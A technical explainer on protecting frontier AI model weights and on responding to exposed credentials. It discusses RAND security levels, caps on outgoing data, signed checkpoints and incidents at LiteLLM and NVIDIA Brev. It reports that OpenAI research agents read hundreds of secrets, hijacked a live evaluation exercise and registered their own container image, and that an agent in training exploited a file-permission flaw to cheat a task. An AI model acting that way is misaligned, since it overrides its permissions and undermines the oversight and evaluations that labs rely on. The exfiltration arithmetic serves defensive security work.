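At SL3, RAND wants several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy of the weights. Two people must also approve any change to the code that guards them. One stolen login or dishonest employee is then not enough to copy the weights or change that code.

The approval rule has to require separate people, not just separate accounts, because an intruder who can create a second account can approve their own request. RAND also warns about shortcuts, such as a "force submit" option or a way to edit the files directly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the rule with cryptography. For example, two people could each hold half of a secret that the key service needs, so that no administrator could skip the check by changing a setting.

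An intruder may also take over two employees' computers. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the interface code takes effect, so other staff have time to notice it. The delay also applies to urgent repairs.

Staff can't approve every read of the weights by hand. If a training run fails at three in the morning, the recovery program needs the last checkpoint immediately. The lab can approve that program in advance to read that run's checkpoints, and reserve case-by-case approval for rarer events, such as copying weights to a new data centre or adding software to the approved list.

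### Narrow interfaces

Most people who use a model don't need its weights as a file, because an inference server can accept text and return text. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests one interface that runs data through the model and another that returns the gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust it. If researchers have access only through these interfaces, someone who steals a researcher's credential can use the model but can't simply download the weights.

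An interface that looks narrow can still leak all of a model's weights. If a function returns one weight at a time, a thief who can call it billions of times can copy them all. In a less obvious example from RAND, an engineer who can choose any loss function (the formula that scores the model's output) can use the scores to work out the weights. A thief can also train another model to imitate the original's answers, so the lab has to watch for unusual request volumes and patterns.

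Narrow interfaces are hardest on researchers who study how models work, because much of their software reads the weights directly. RAND proposes that these researchers instead use an isolated computer in a room where nobody may bring or remove electronic devices. They can run any code there, but they must travel to the room and can't use online tools.

### A cap on outgoing data

Weights are large, while most research results are small. A lab can therefore limit how much data leaves the place where the weights are. Even a thief who gets past every other barrier then has to take the weights out slowly:

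```
time  =  size in bytes × 8 / speed in bits per second

2 TB at 10 gigabits a second:   16,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000,000  =  1,600 seconds, or 27 minutes
2 TB at 10 megabits a second:   16,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000      =  1,600,000 seconds, or 18.5 days
```

Eighteen days may be long enough for the security team to notice, but the thief may not need all two terabytes. Models often work well with each weight rounded to four bits, and part of a model may be useful by itself. RAND advises labs to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size, which is 200 gigabytes here:

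| Cap | Time to take 2 TB | Time to take 200 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 1.9 days |
| 50 GB a month (RAND's limit for an isolated network at SL5) | 40 months | 4 months |
| 5% of the weights a year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the weights a year (RAND's example for some SL3 interfaces) | 100 years | 10 years |

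For a model of this size, the SL5 limit is six times as high as the SL4 limit, although SL5 also requires several people to approve every transfer. A lab should calculate both limits and use the lower one.

Individual allowances also add up. RAND suggests giving approved researchers one gigabyte a month each, with perhaps 50 accounts. An intruder who controlled all 50 could take 600 gigabytes a year, or 30% of this model, far above RAND's own 1%. The cap therefore has to cover all accounts and connections together.

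The cap on the data transfer rate should also be physical. RAND suggests cables that can't carry more than the permitted rate, because an intruder can switch off a limit set in software.

#### Where a cap doesn't fit

Serving customers takes much more bandwidth than research. Suppose 100,000 people are using the model at once, and each receives 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token. That is 160 megabits a second, enough to transfer two terabytes in 28 hours. If the lab caps the bandwidth of each of its 100 inference copies separately, each needs only 1.6 megabits a second. An intruder who controls a single copy would then need 116 days to transfer the same amount, but an intruder who controls all 100 would still need only 28 hours.

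Training across several sites is harder still, because the sites must exchange updates that may be as large as the weights. Exchanging two terabytes a day takes about 185 megabits a second, and a thief could use the same link. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would require staff to carry these updates between sites on encrypted disks. They acknowledge that this could make training across sites impractical, and list it among their main unsolved problems.

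### When one administrator controls every barrier

RAND also requires independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent only if it would hold with all the others completely broken. Five barriers that obey the same administrator credential are therefore one layer:

| Barrier | What a thief with that credential can do | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
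| Checkpoint keys | Give their own account permission to decrypt | Run the key service in a separate cloud account with different administrators |
| Attestation | Add their own program to the approved list | Require two people outside the cluster team to sign each change to the list |
| Two-person approval | Create the second approver | Have another team register approvers' hardware keys |
| Narrow interface | Install a version that returns the weights | Run only code that a separate build system has signed |
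| Cap on outgoing data | Raise the limit | Use a physically slow connection |

This risk is realistic, since the 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's own security monitoring. A lab can test its barriers by adding them to the reach calculation as points that an intruder can take over. If any single credential reaches every barrier, the lab should first move the key service out of that credential's reach. The slow connection is the only barrier in the table that no stolen credential can change, though an intruder could still look for another way to get the weights out.

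### Training clusters as targets

An intruder who can write to a training cluster can change how the finished model behaves without taking the weights, and the lab might not notice until long after release.

Weak access control can also change a model without an outsider's involvement. During training, one of OpenAI's agents had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw that let it write files where the original was stored, then copied the original into its answer. The grading system rewarded the answer, and training reinforced the behaviour. A model trained with excess permissions can therefore learn to look for more of them.

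Test results are at risk too. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI took over the connection points of a live ExploitGym exercise that other agents were using. Anyone with that control could falsify the scores a lab uses to make safety decisions.

Stolen computing time is easier to measure. At an assumed price of two dollars per processor-hour, an intruder who uses 1,000 processors for a weekend costs the lab $96,000. A lab can detect the theft by comparing the hours its processors were busy with the hours its scheduler assigned to known jobs. The scheduler's records must be stored where the cluster's administrators can't edit them.

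#### Signed code and checkpoints

Signatures let a cluster reject altered files. The build system signs a fingerprint of each container image, and the cluster checks the signature before starting the image. This would protect against an attack like the one in July, when agents put their own image under a trusted name in OpenAI's registry. The registry could still deliver the wrong image, but the cluster would not start it.

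For each checkpoint, the training job should sign a list containing the cryptographic hash of every file, the name of the run and the step number. The recovery program then checks the list before loading anything. Without the run name and step number, an intruder could substitute an old checkpoint whose signature is still valid.

A signature shows only who produced a file and that nobody has changed it since. If someone has poisoned the training data, the training job will still sign the resulting checkpoint. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes automatic checks, with people reviewing what the checks flag. They concede that no current method reliably catches a skilled attacker. They also want labs to record which version of the checks screened each dataset, so staff can screen it again when the checks improve.

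A thief with the signing key can sign an altered checkpoint, and the recovery program will load it. A stolen signing key is harder to recover from than a stolen token, because tokens expire within hours but a lab may need its checkpoints for years. If the lab stops trusting the key, it also rejects every genuine file the key has signed.

If a lab logs signatures on a separate system where nobody can change old entries, staff can keep trusting files logged before a signing key was stolen and recheck only the later ones, provided they know when the theft happened. Using separate keys to sign images, checkpoints and login tokens also helps, because a thief who copies a registry's token key can't use it to sign a checkpoint.

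### What the labs have done

OpenAI's report on the July incident describes no theft of weights, but by 23 July the company had shut down all work using the family of research models behind the intrusion and restricted access to their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. On 29 July, six days after the first restrictions, staff found another checkpoint from the same family still running with little traffic, and shut it down. A delay that long during an emergency shows how useful an up-to-date list of copies would be.

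OpenAI also moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began rekeying them. Its report doesn't say whether this meant re-encrypting whole checkpoints or only their keys, or when the work would finish. OpenAI's new controls include alarms for unusual volumes of outgoing data on approved connections. Unlike an alarm, a hard cap on outgoing data doesn't depend on someone responding in time, but the report gives no figure for one.

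Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to its model weights, and that it had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of the company's AI research teams. The recommendation is for future models and doesn't show what protects the current ones.

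Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former security leader from Google DeepMind, contributed to the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it, so their involvement doesn't commit the companies to it.

Outsiders can check very little of this. RAND advises labs at SL4 to keep important details of their weight security secret, since a thief could use them. An auditor inside the lab could check much more. RAND recommends storing the weights alongside a harmless program that constantly tries to copy itself and contact the internet. An auditor could ask for the results of that test, measure how fast data can leave, and compare the list of approved copies with the copies actually in storage.

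### How much protection is worth its cost

RAND's experts argued most about the measures that slow research. Some insisted that weights can't be secure if more than a few dozen people have access, while others called cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical. RAND's figures for SL3 are a compromise, allowing up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, up to 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies.

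They were just as divided over caps on outgoing data. Supporters thought a cap would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while opponents thought it would fail to stop theft and severely harm research. Judging by the arithmetic, both can be right about different clusters. A training cluster at a single site sends out little besides logs and results, so a tight cap barely affects its work. A cluster that serves customers or trains jointly with another site can't work under the same cap.

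Inside an enclave, nobody could run code before it had been tested and signed, which would rule out the trial and error that many researchers rely on. Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce this disruption by keeping most research outside the enclaves, where researchers and AI agents could still try out new code quickly on machines that can't read the weights.

A lab can begin with measures that researchers will hardly notice, such as removing stray copies, giving each checkpoint its own key and putting the key service under separate administrators. Isolated rooms and bans on untested code are much more expensive and make sense mainly for models that would be dangerous if stolen. Secrecy matters little for a model that the lab plans to publish, but the lab still has to protect the training run from tampering.

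## What to do when a key may have been exposed

On 27 May 2026, LiteLLM, which makes the AI gateway of the same name, accidentally published a master key in a public code repository. The key gave access to the company's own installation of an experimental tool for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the change and marked the exposed keys for revocation. But the company's own analysis, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), reports that "key revocation did not occur for the master key".

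An intruder used the key 136 days later, on 10 October. LiteLLM had given the tool an unrestricted login token belonging to an owner of its GitHub organisation so that the tool's agents could propose code changes. The intruder took the token and gained control of every repository. GitHub normally makes owners confirm their identity again before some sensitive changes, but not when a program uses this kind of token.

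Next, the intruder added build instructions to branches of internal repositories. When the builds ran, they sent out the secrets they had access to, including two engineers' GitHub tokens.

After an earlier compromise in March, LiteLLM had required a special account to approve each release that an engineer started. That account worked only from one laptop in the office, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed the rule to ship fixes faster, letting any engineer approve a release that another had started. The intruder used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token could have switched off the rule anyway, but this would have left more traces in the audit log.

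On 21 October the release system published LiteLLM 1.107.0, which contained malware that collected credentials. It stayed on the Python package index for an hour and 44 minutes, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The Vanguard USA traces that figure to public download statistics, which include automatic builds, so the number of organisations that installed it may be far lower. The intruder was trying stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload.

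### The order of work

A lab that suspects an intruder has its credentials should work in this order:

1. Preserve the evidence, because the later steps destroy some of it and the intruder may delete the rest.
2. Close the way in. Otherwise the intruder can steal the new credentials too.
3. Revoke whatever can create or fetch other credentials: signing keys, administrator accounts and access to the secrets store.
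4. Revoke the remaining credentials, starting with those that have the most reach.
5. Rebuild every machine and program that the intruder could have changed.

The case is simpler when a key turns up in a public repository and there is no sign that anyone has used it. The key itself is what would give an attacker access, so staff should revoke it at once and read the issuer's logs afterwards.

#### Evidence

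Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the intruder used a third engineer's account to delete the records of the release, which left investigators with fewer logs. A lab that already copies its logs to a separate system only needs to save the memory and disks of the affected machines. Saving them shouldn't delay the next step by more than a few minutes, because one person can take the copies while another cuts network connections.

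Deleting a suspicious pod makes the API server reject its token, but also destroys the pod's memory and files. It is better to block the pod's network access first, copy any memory and files that are needed, and then delete the pod.

#### The way in

LiteLLM locked its public registries so that nobody could publish to them. Once it suspected that the intruder had staff accounts, it removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one it was confident was safe.

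On 21 October the company suspected that the intruder had used a recently patched software flaw, but two days later it identified the master key as the way in. If staff had done nothing except install the patch, the key would still have worked. Until investigators are sure how the intruder got in, the lab should close every plausible route or disconnect the affected system.

#### Revoking and replacing

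On an infected machine, revoking an old credential and issuing a new one need to happen at different times. The LiteLLM malware ran every time Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. IT-Administrator reports the company's advice not to run Python's package installer on an infected machine, since that would start the malware again. Users should instead delete the malicious files directly, stop the background process, preferably rebuild the environment, and then change their credentials.

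Waiting until an infected machine is rebuilt to revoke its credentials is risky, because thieves test Amazon keys within hours. Staff can revoke the old credentials immediately from a clean computer and hold back the new ones until the rebuild is finished.

### Replacing tokens before the signing key

Suppose a thief has copied a research cluster's signing key, and the lab's secrets store accepts tokens signed with it. The lab needs to replace 300 tokens and 40 database passwords:

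| Time | Tokens and passwords first | Signing key first |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Staff issue 300 new tokens and 40 new passwords | Staff make every verifier drop the old key, and issue 300 tokens signed with a new one |
| 14:20 | The thief forges a token for the secrets store and reads the 40 new passwords | The thief forges a token, and the store rejects it |
| 15:00 | Staff replace the signing key, which cancels the 300 tokens they have just issued | Staff replace the 40 passwords |
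| 16:00 | The thief has 40 working passwords | The thief has no working password |

If staff start with the tokens, they have to issue all 300 twice, and they may not realise that the new passwords are already stolen. If they start with the signing key, any old passwords the thief already had keep working until 15:00, because the databases check passwords themselves and replacing the key doesn't affect them. A second person should therefore start replacing the passwords as soon as verifiers have stopped accepting the key.

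An intruder with an administrator account can read the new signing key or switch off the rules that protect it. Staff should therefore deal with signing keys, administrator accounts and the secrets store within minutes of each other. They also need one administrator login that the intruder can't have reached, or they may lock themselves out.

#### The remaining credentials

OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets in July. Replacing that many at ten minutes each would take ten people about 16 hours, so the order matters. The reach calculation determines most of it. Keys for AI services should also be near the front, even if they open nothing else, because thieves start running up charges immediately. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* describes two stolen credentials for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. A thief used one of them to make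 about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours.

LiteLLM revoked all its tokens for internal systems and outside suppliers, including those it had no particular reason to think were stolen. That was sensible because an intruder had had access to its build system for 11 days. A lab with complete logs can revoke fewer credentials and interrupt fewer people.

#### What to rebuild

The lab should rebuild any machine where the intruder had root access, and any software its build system produced while the intruder could change the build instructions. A valid signature doesn't show that this software is safe, because a project's own pipeline can sign a malicious release, as LiteLLM's did.

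According to LiteLLM, the company replaced its image-signing key on 23 October and had stopped storing a long-term signing key by 15 November. It now uses "keyless" signing, in which each build signs with a temporary key and a short-lived certificate. This leaves no permanent key to steal, but an intruder who controls the company's pipeline can still get a bad release signed.

### Finding what the intruder left behind

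The search should cover the whole period since the exposure, even if the first known misuse came much later. At LiteLLM it should start on 27 May, since anyone could have copied the key before 10 October. Overwriting the change in the repository was not enough to prevent copying, because others may have copied the change and GitHub can still show it to anyone who knows its ID.

| What to look for | Where | Warning sign |
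|---|---|---|
| New accounts and roles | Every system's user list, including databases and the code host | Nobody can say who requested it |
| Long-lived tokens | Issuers' lists, login keys on servers, connected applications | An expiry date far later than usual, or none |
| Enrolled machines | The VPN, the build system and each cluster's list of nodes | No matching purchase, rental or job |
| Build instructions | Every branch, including those that nobody merged | Commands that read secrets or contact outside addresses |
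| Copies of keys | Caches, logs, registries and public sites | A match with a fingerprint in the inventory |

Staff can look for an intruder's accounts by comparing the current account list with one from a backup made before the exposure and explaining each difference. This is more reliable than searching for odd names, which a careful intruder will avoid. Help Net Security reports that LiteLLM found an unexpected account with a harmless-looking name in its internal system. The same comparison works for VPN machines and Kubernetes role bindings.

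Copies of keys are the hardest to find. The signing key that OpenAI's agents left in a cache was encrypted, so a search for the key's text would have missed it. Staff should also look for new files that nobody can explain, especially in places many programs can write to. They can search public code repositories and paste sites but not a thief's own computer, so the lab has to make any surviving copy useless.

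Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, told customers of a breach on 9 November 2026, its second within weeks, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A second breach can come from something left over from the first, a credential that staff forgot to revoke, or an unrelated flaw. A lab that is breached again should repeat the whole search, because the first one may have missed something.

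### Proving that a revoked key no longer works

Thieves stole keys from many LiteLLM users in the March compromise. Almost five months later, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said some of those keys still worked, although the affected organisations had announced replacing them all, according to Channel 24's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026). Many services let old and new keys work at the same time, so a team can move its programs to the new key and forget to disable the old one.

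The lab can test this directly:

1. Keep one copy of the old credential offline.
2. List every verifier that ever accepted it, including backup sites, trial systems and outside suppliers.
3. Send each verifier a harmless request with the new credential, such as asking which account is calling. It should succeed, which confirms that the test itself works.
4. Send the same request with the old credential. A web service should return error 401, not 403.
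5. Repeat the test once all caches have expired and again after restoring any system from a backup, which can bring old accounts and keys back. Then destroy the copy.

Staff test a signing key by sending a newly signed token, as in a planned rotation, and a VPN key by trying to enrol a machine.

Disabling an exposed credential blocks new logins but doesn't end connections that are already open. Many databases check a password only when a program connects, so an intruder who connected before the password was changed can keep reading data. Staff also need to close existing sessions, including remote logins to servers.

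A simple program could try every key on the revocation list each hour and page someone if one still works after a day. LiteLLM's master key would have failed this test on the first day. Because the program has to hold live keys, it needs strong protection and should delete each key once every verifier rejects it.

### NVIDIA Brev

NVIDIA's Brev service gives developers access to cloud machines through SSH, a standard method of logging in to a remote computer. Tom's Hardware reports unauthorised activity on the service from 4 to 20 October 2026 that may have exposed the SSH keys Brev had set up. NVIDIA replaced the keys that month and updated customers' machines itself.

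Removing an exposed SSH key for customers is faster and more complete than asking each of them to change it, since some would not read the message. But it doesn't remove anything an intruder installed while the key worked. An intruder could have added another login key or copied the cloud credentials stored on the machine.

NVIDIA said it had found no evidence that anyone had misused the keys. It did not disclose how the intruders got in or whether they had reached customers' data. A careful customer would therefore check each machine's list of permitted SSH keys, replace any credentials stored on the machine, and rebuild it if it held anything valuable.

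Wiz counted at least nine platforms for AI developers that had security incidents in October. A lab that uses several of them should know which of its credentials each one holds, so that it doesn't have to work this out after a supplier's warning arrives.

### Which alerts should wake someone

The earlier a lab notices a theft, the fewer credentials it has to replace, which is why the alert that paged nobody at Hugging Face was so costly. Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, compared that intrusion with its own alert rules. It recommends watching for the theft and use of credentials, whichever program is responsible. Three of the signals below appear among its rules, and the fourth comes from comparing tokens with the issuer's records:

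| Signal | Why it is suspicious | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| A credential used from a new place | A thief usually works from another machine | A new data centre, or a researcher who is travelling |
| A service account listing its own permissions | A program built for one task rarely needs to ask what it may do | A deployment tool checking its access |
| One account reading many secrets | Few programs need more than a handful | A backup, or many programs restarting together |
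| A token that no issuer recorded | Someone may have copied the signing key | A lost or late log entry |

Elastic worked from public accounts of the intrusion and replayed it with invented data. It doesn't claim that its rules cover everything the agents tried. The list is a useful place to start, but it doesn't show that the rules would have caught the agents in time.

#### False alarms

Most of these signals usually have a harmless cause. If a lab has 5,000 service accounts and each of the first three signals wrongly flags 1% of them every day, each signal produces 50 false alarms a day. That is far more than anyone can investigate at night, so people soon learn to ignore the pager.

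Requiring two signals from the same account helps a great deal. If two particular signals were independent, both would appear wrongly on the same account only once every two days:

```
one signal:     5,000 × 0.01           =  50 false alarms a day
two signals:    5,000 × 0.01 × 0.01    =  0.5 false alarms a day
```

They aren't fully independent, since installing new software can cause several at once, so the real figure will be higher. Waiting for a second signal also gives a fast intruder more time.

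Context can remove many false alarms without adding a delay. An evaluation sandbox does not change location, so use of its credential from outside the lab's network should page someone immediately, while a researcher's login from a new city can wait for a second signal. Elastic advises using the machine's role and the program that started the activity to filter out routine alerts, such as those from repeated package installations on build machines. It warns against exempting approved AI agents from alerts about stolen credentials, because an intruder may be working through one.

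An unrecorded token deserves a page by itself, because harmless cases should be rare if the issuer keeps its records properly.

The lab can also suspend an account automatically and let a person decide whether to restore it. This works for an evaluation sandbox, where a false alarm means repeating one test. A false alarm could be far more disruptive for an account that keeps a month-long training run going, so a person should decide whether to suspend that account.

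Whoever is paged must have the access needed to respond. On 21 October, LiteLLM's malicious container images stayed available for 57 minutes after the Python package had been removed, because staff had to wake the people with access to the container registry.

### A drill

A lab can practise all of this in an afternoon, using an evaluation cluster where a failure is cheap:

1. The organiser creates a key for a harmless account, installs it in a few test services and places a copy in a file that the lab's scanners should search.
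2. The organiser also plants five leftovers: a new account, a long-lived token, an enrolled machine, a build instruction on an unused branch, and a copy of a test key in a cache.
3. The on-call engineer receives an alert about the key and revokes it, without help from the organiser.
4. The team assumes that the cluster's signing key is stolen as well, and replaces it as an emergency.
5. The team searches for leftovers, and then tests the old credentials against every verifier.

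These measures show where the lab is slow. The targets are only suggestions for a first attempt:

| Measure | How to take it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to revoke one key | From the alert until the last verifier refuses the key | 15 minutes |
| Time to rotate one cluster | From the decision until every verifier refuses the old signing key and every program has a new token | 1 hour |
| Share of credentials with a known owner | Choose 50 at random from the inventory and message the listed owners | 95% confirm within a day |
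| Leftovers found | Count them before the organiser reveals the rest | All five |

A lab must measure revocation time up to the point when every system refuses the key. If it stops measuring when someone marks the task as done, it could record a fast revocation for a key that still works, as LiteLLM's did for months.

A name in the inventory counts as a known owner only if that person replies and can replace the credential, since some will have left the company or changed teams. If 45 of 50 sampled owners confirm, the true share could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%, so a small change between two drills could be due to chance. A lab with a few hundred credentials may as well check them all once a year.

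At least one drill a year should be held at night, without the people who wrote the procedure. They know the steps that the instructions leave out, and may do them without noticing the omission.
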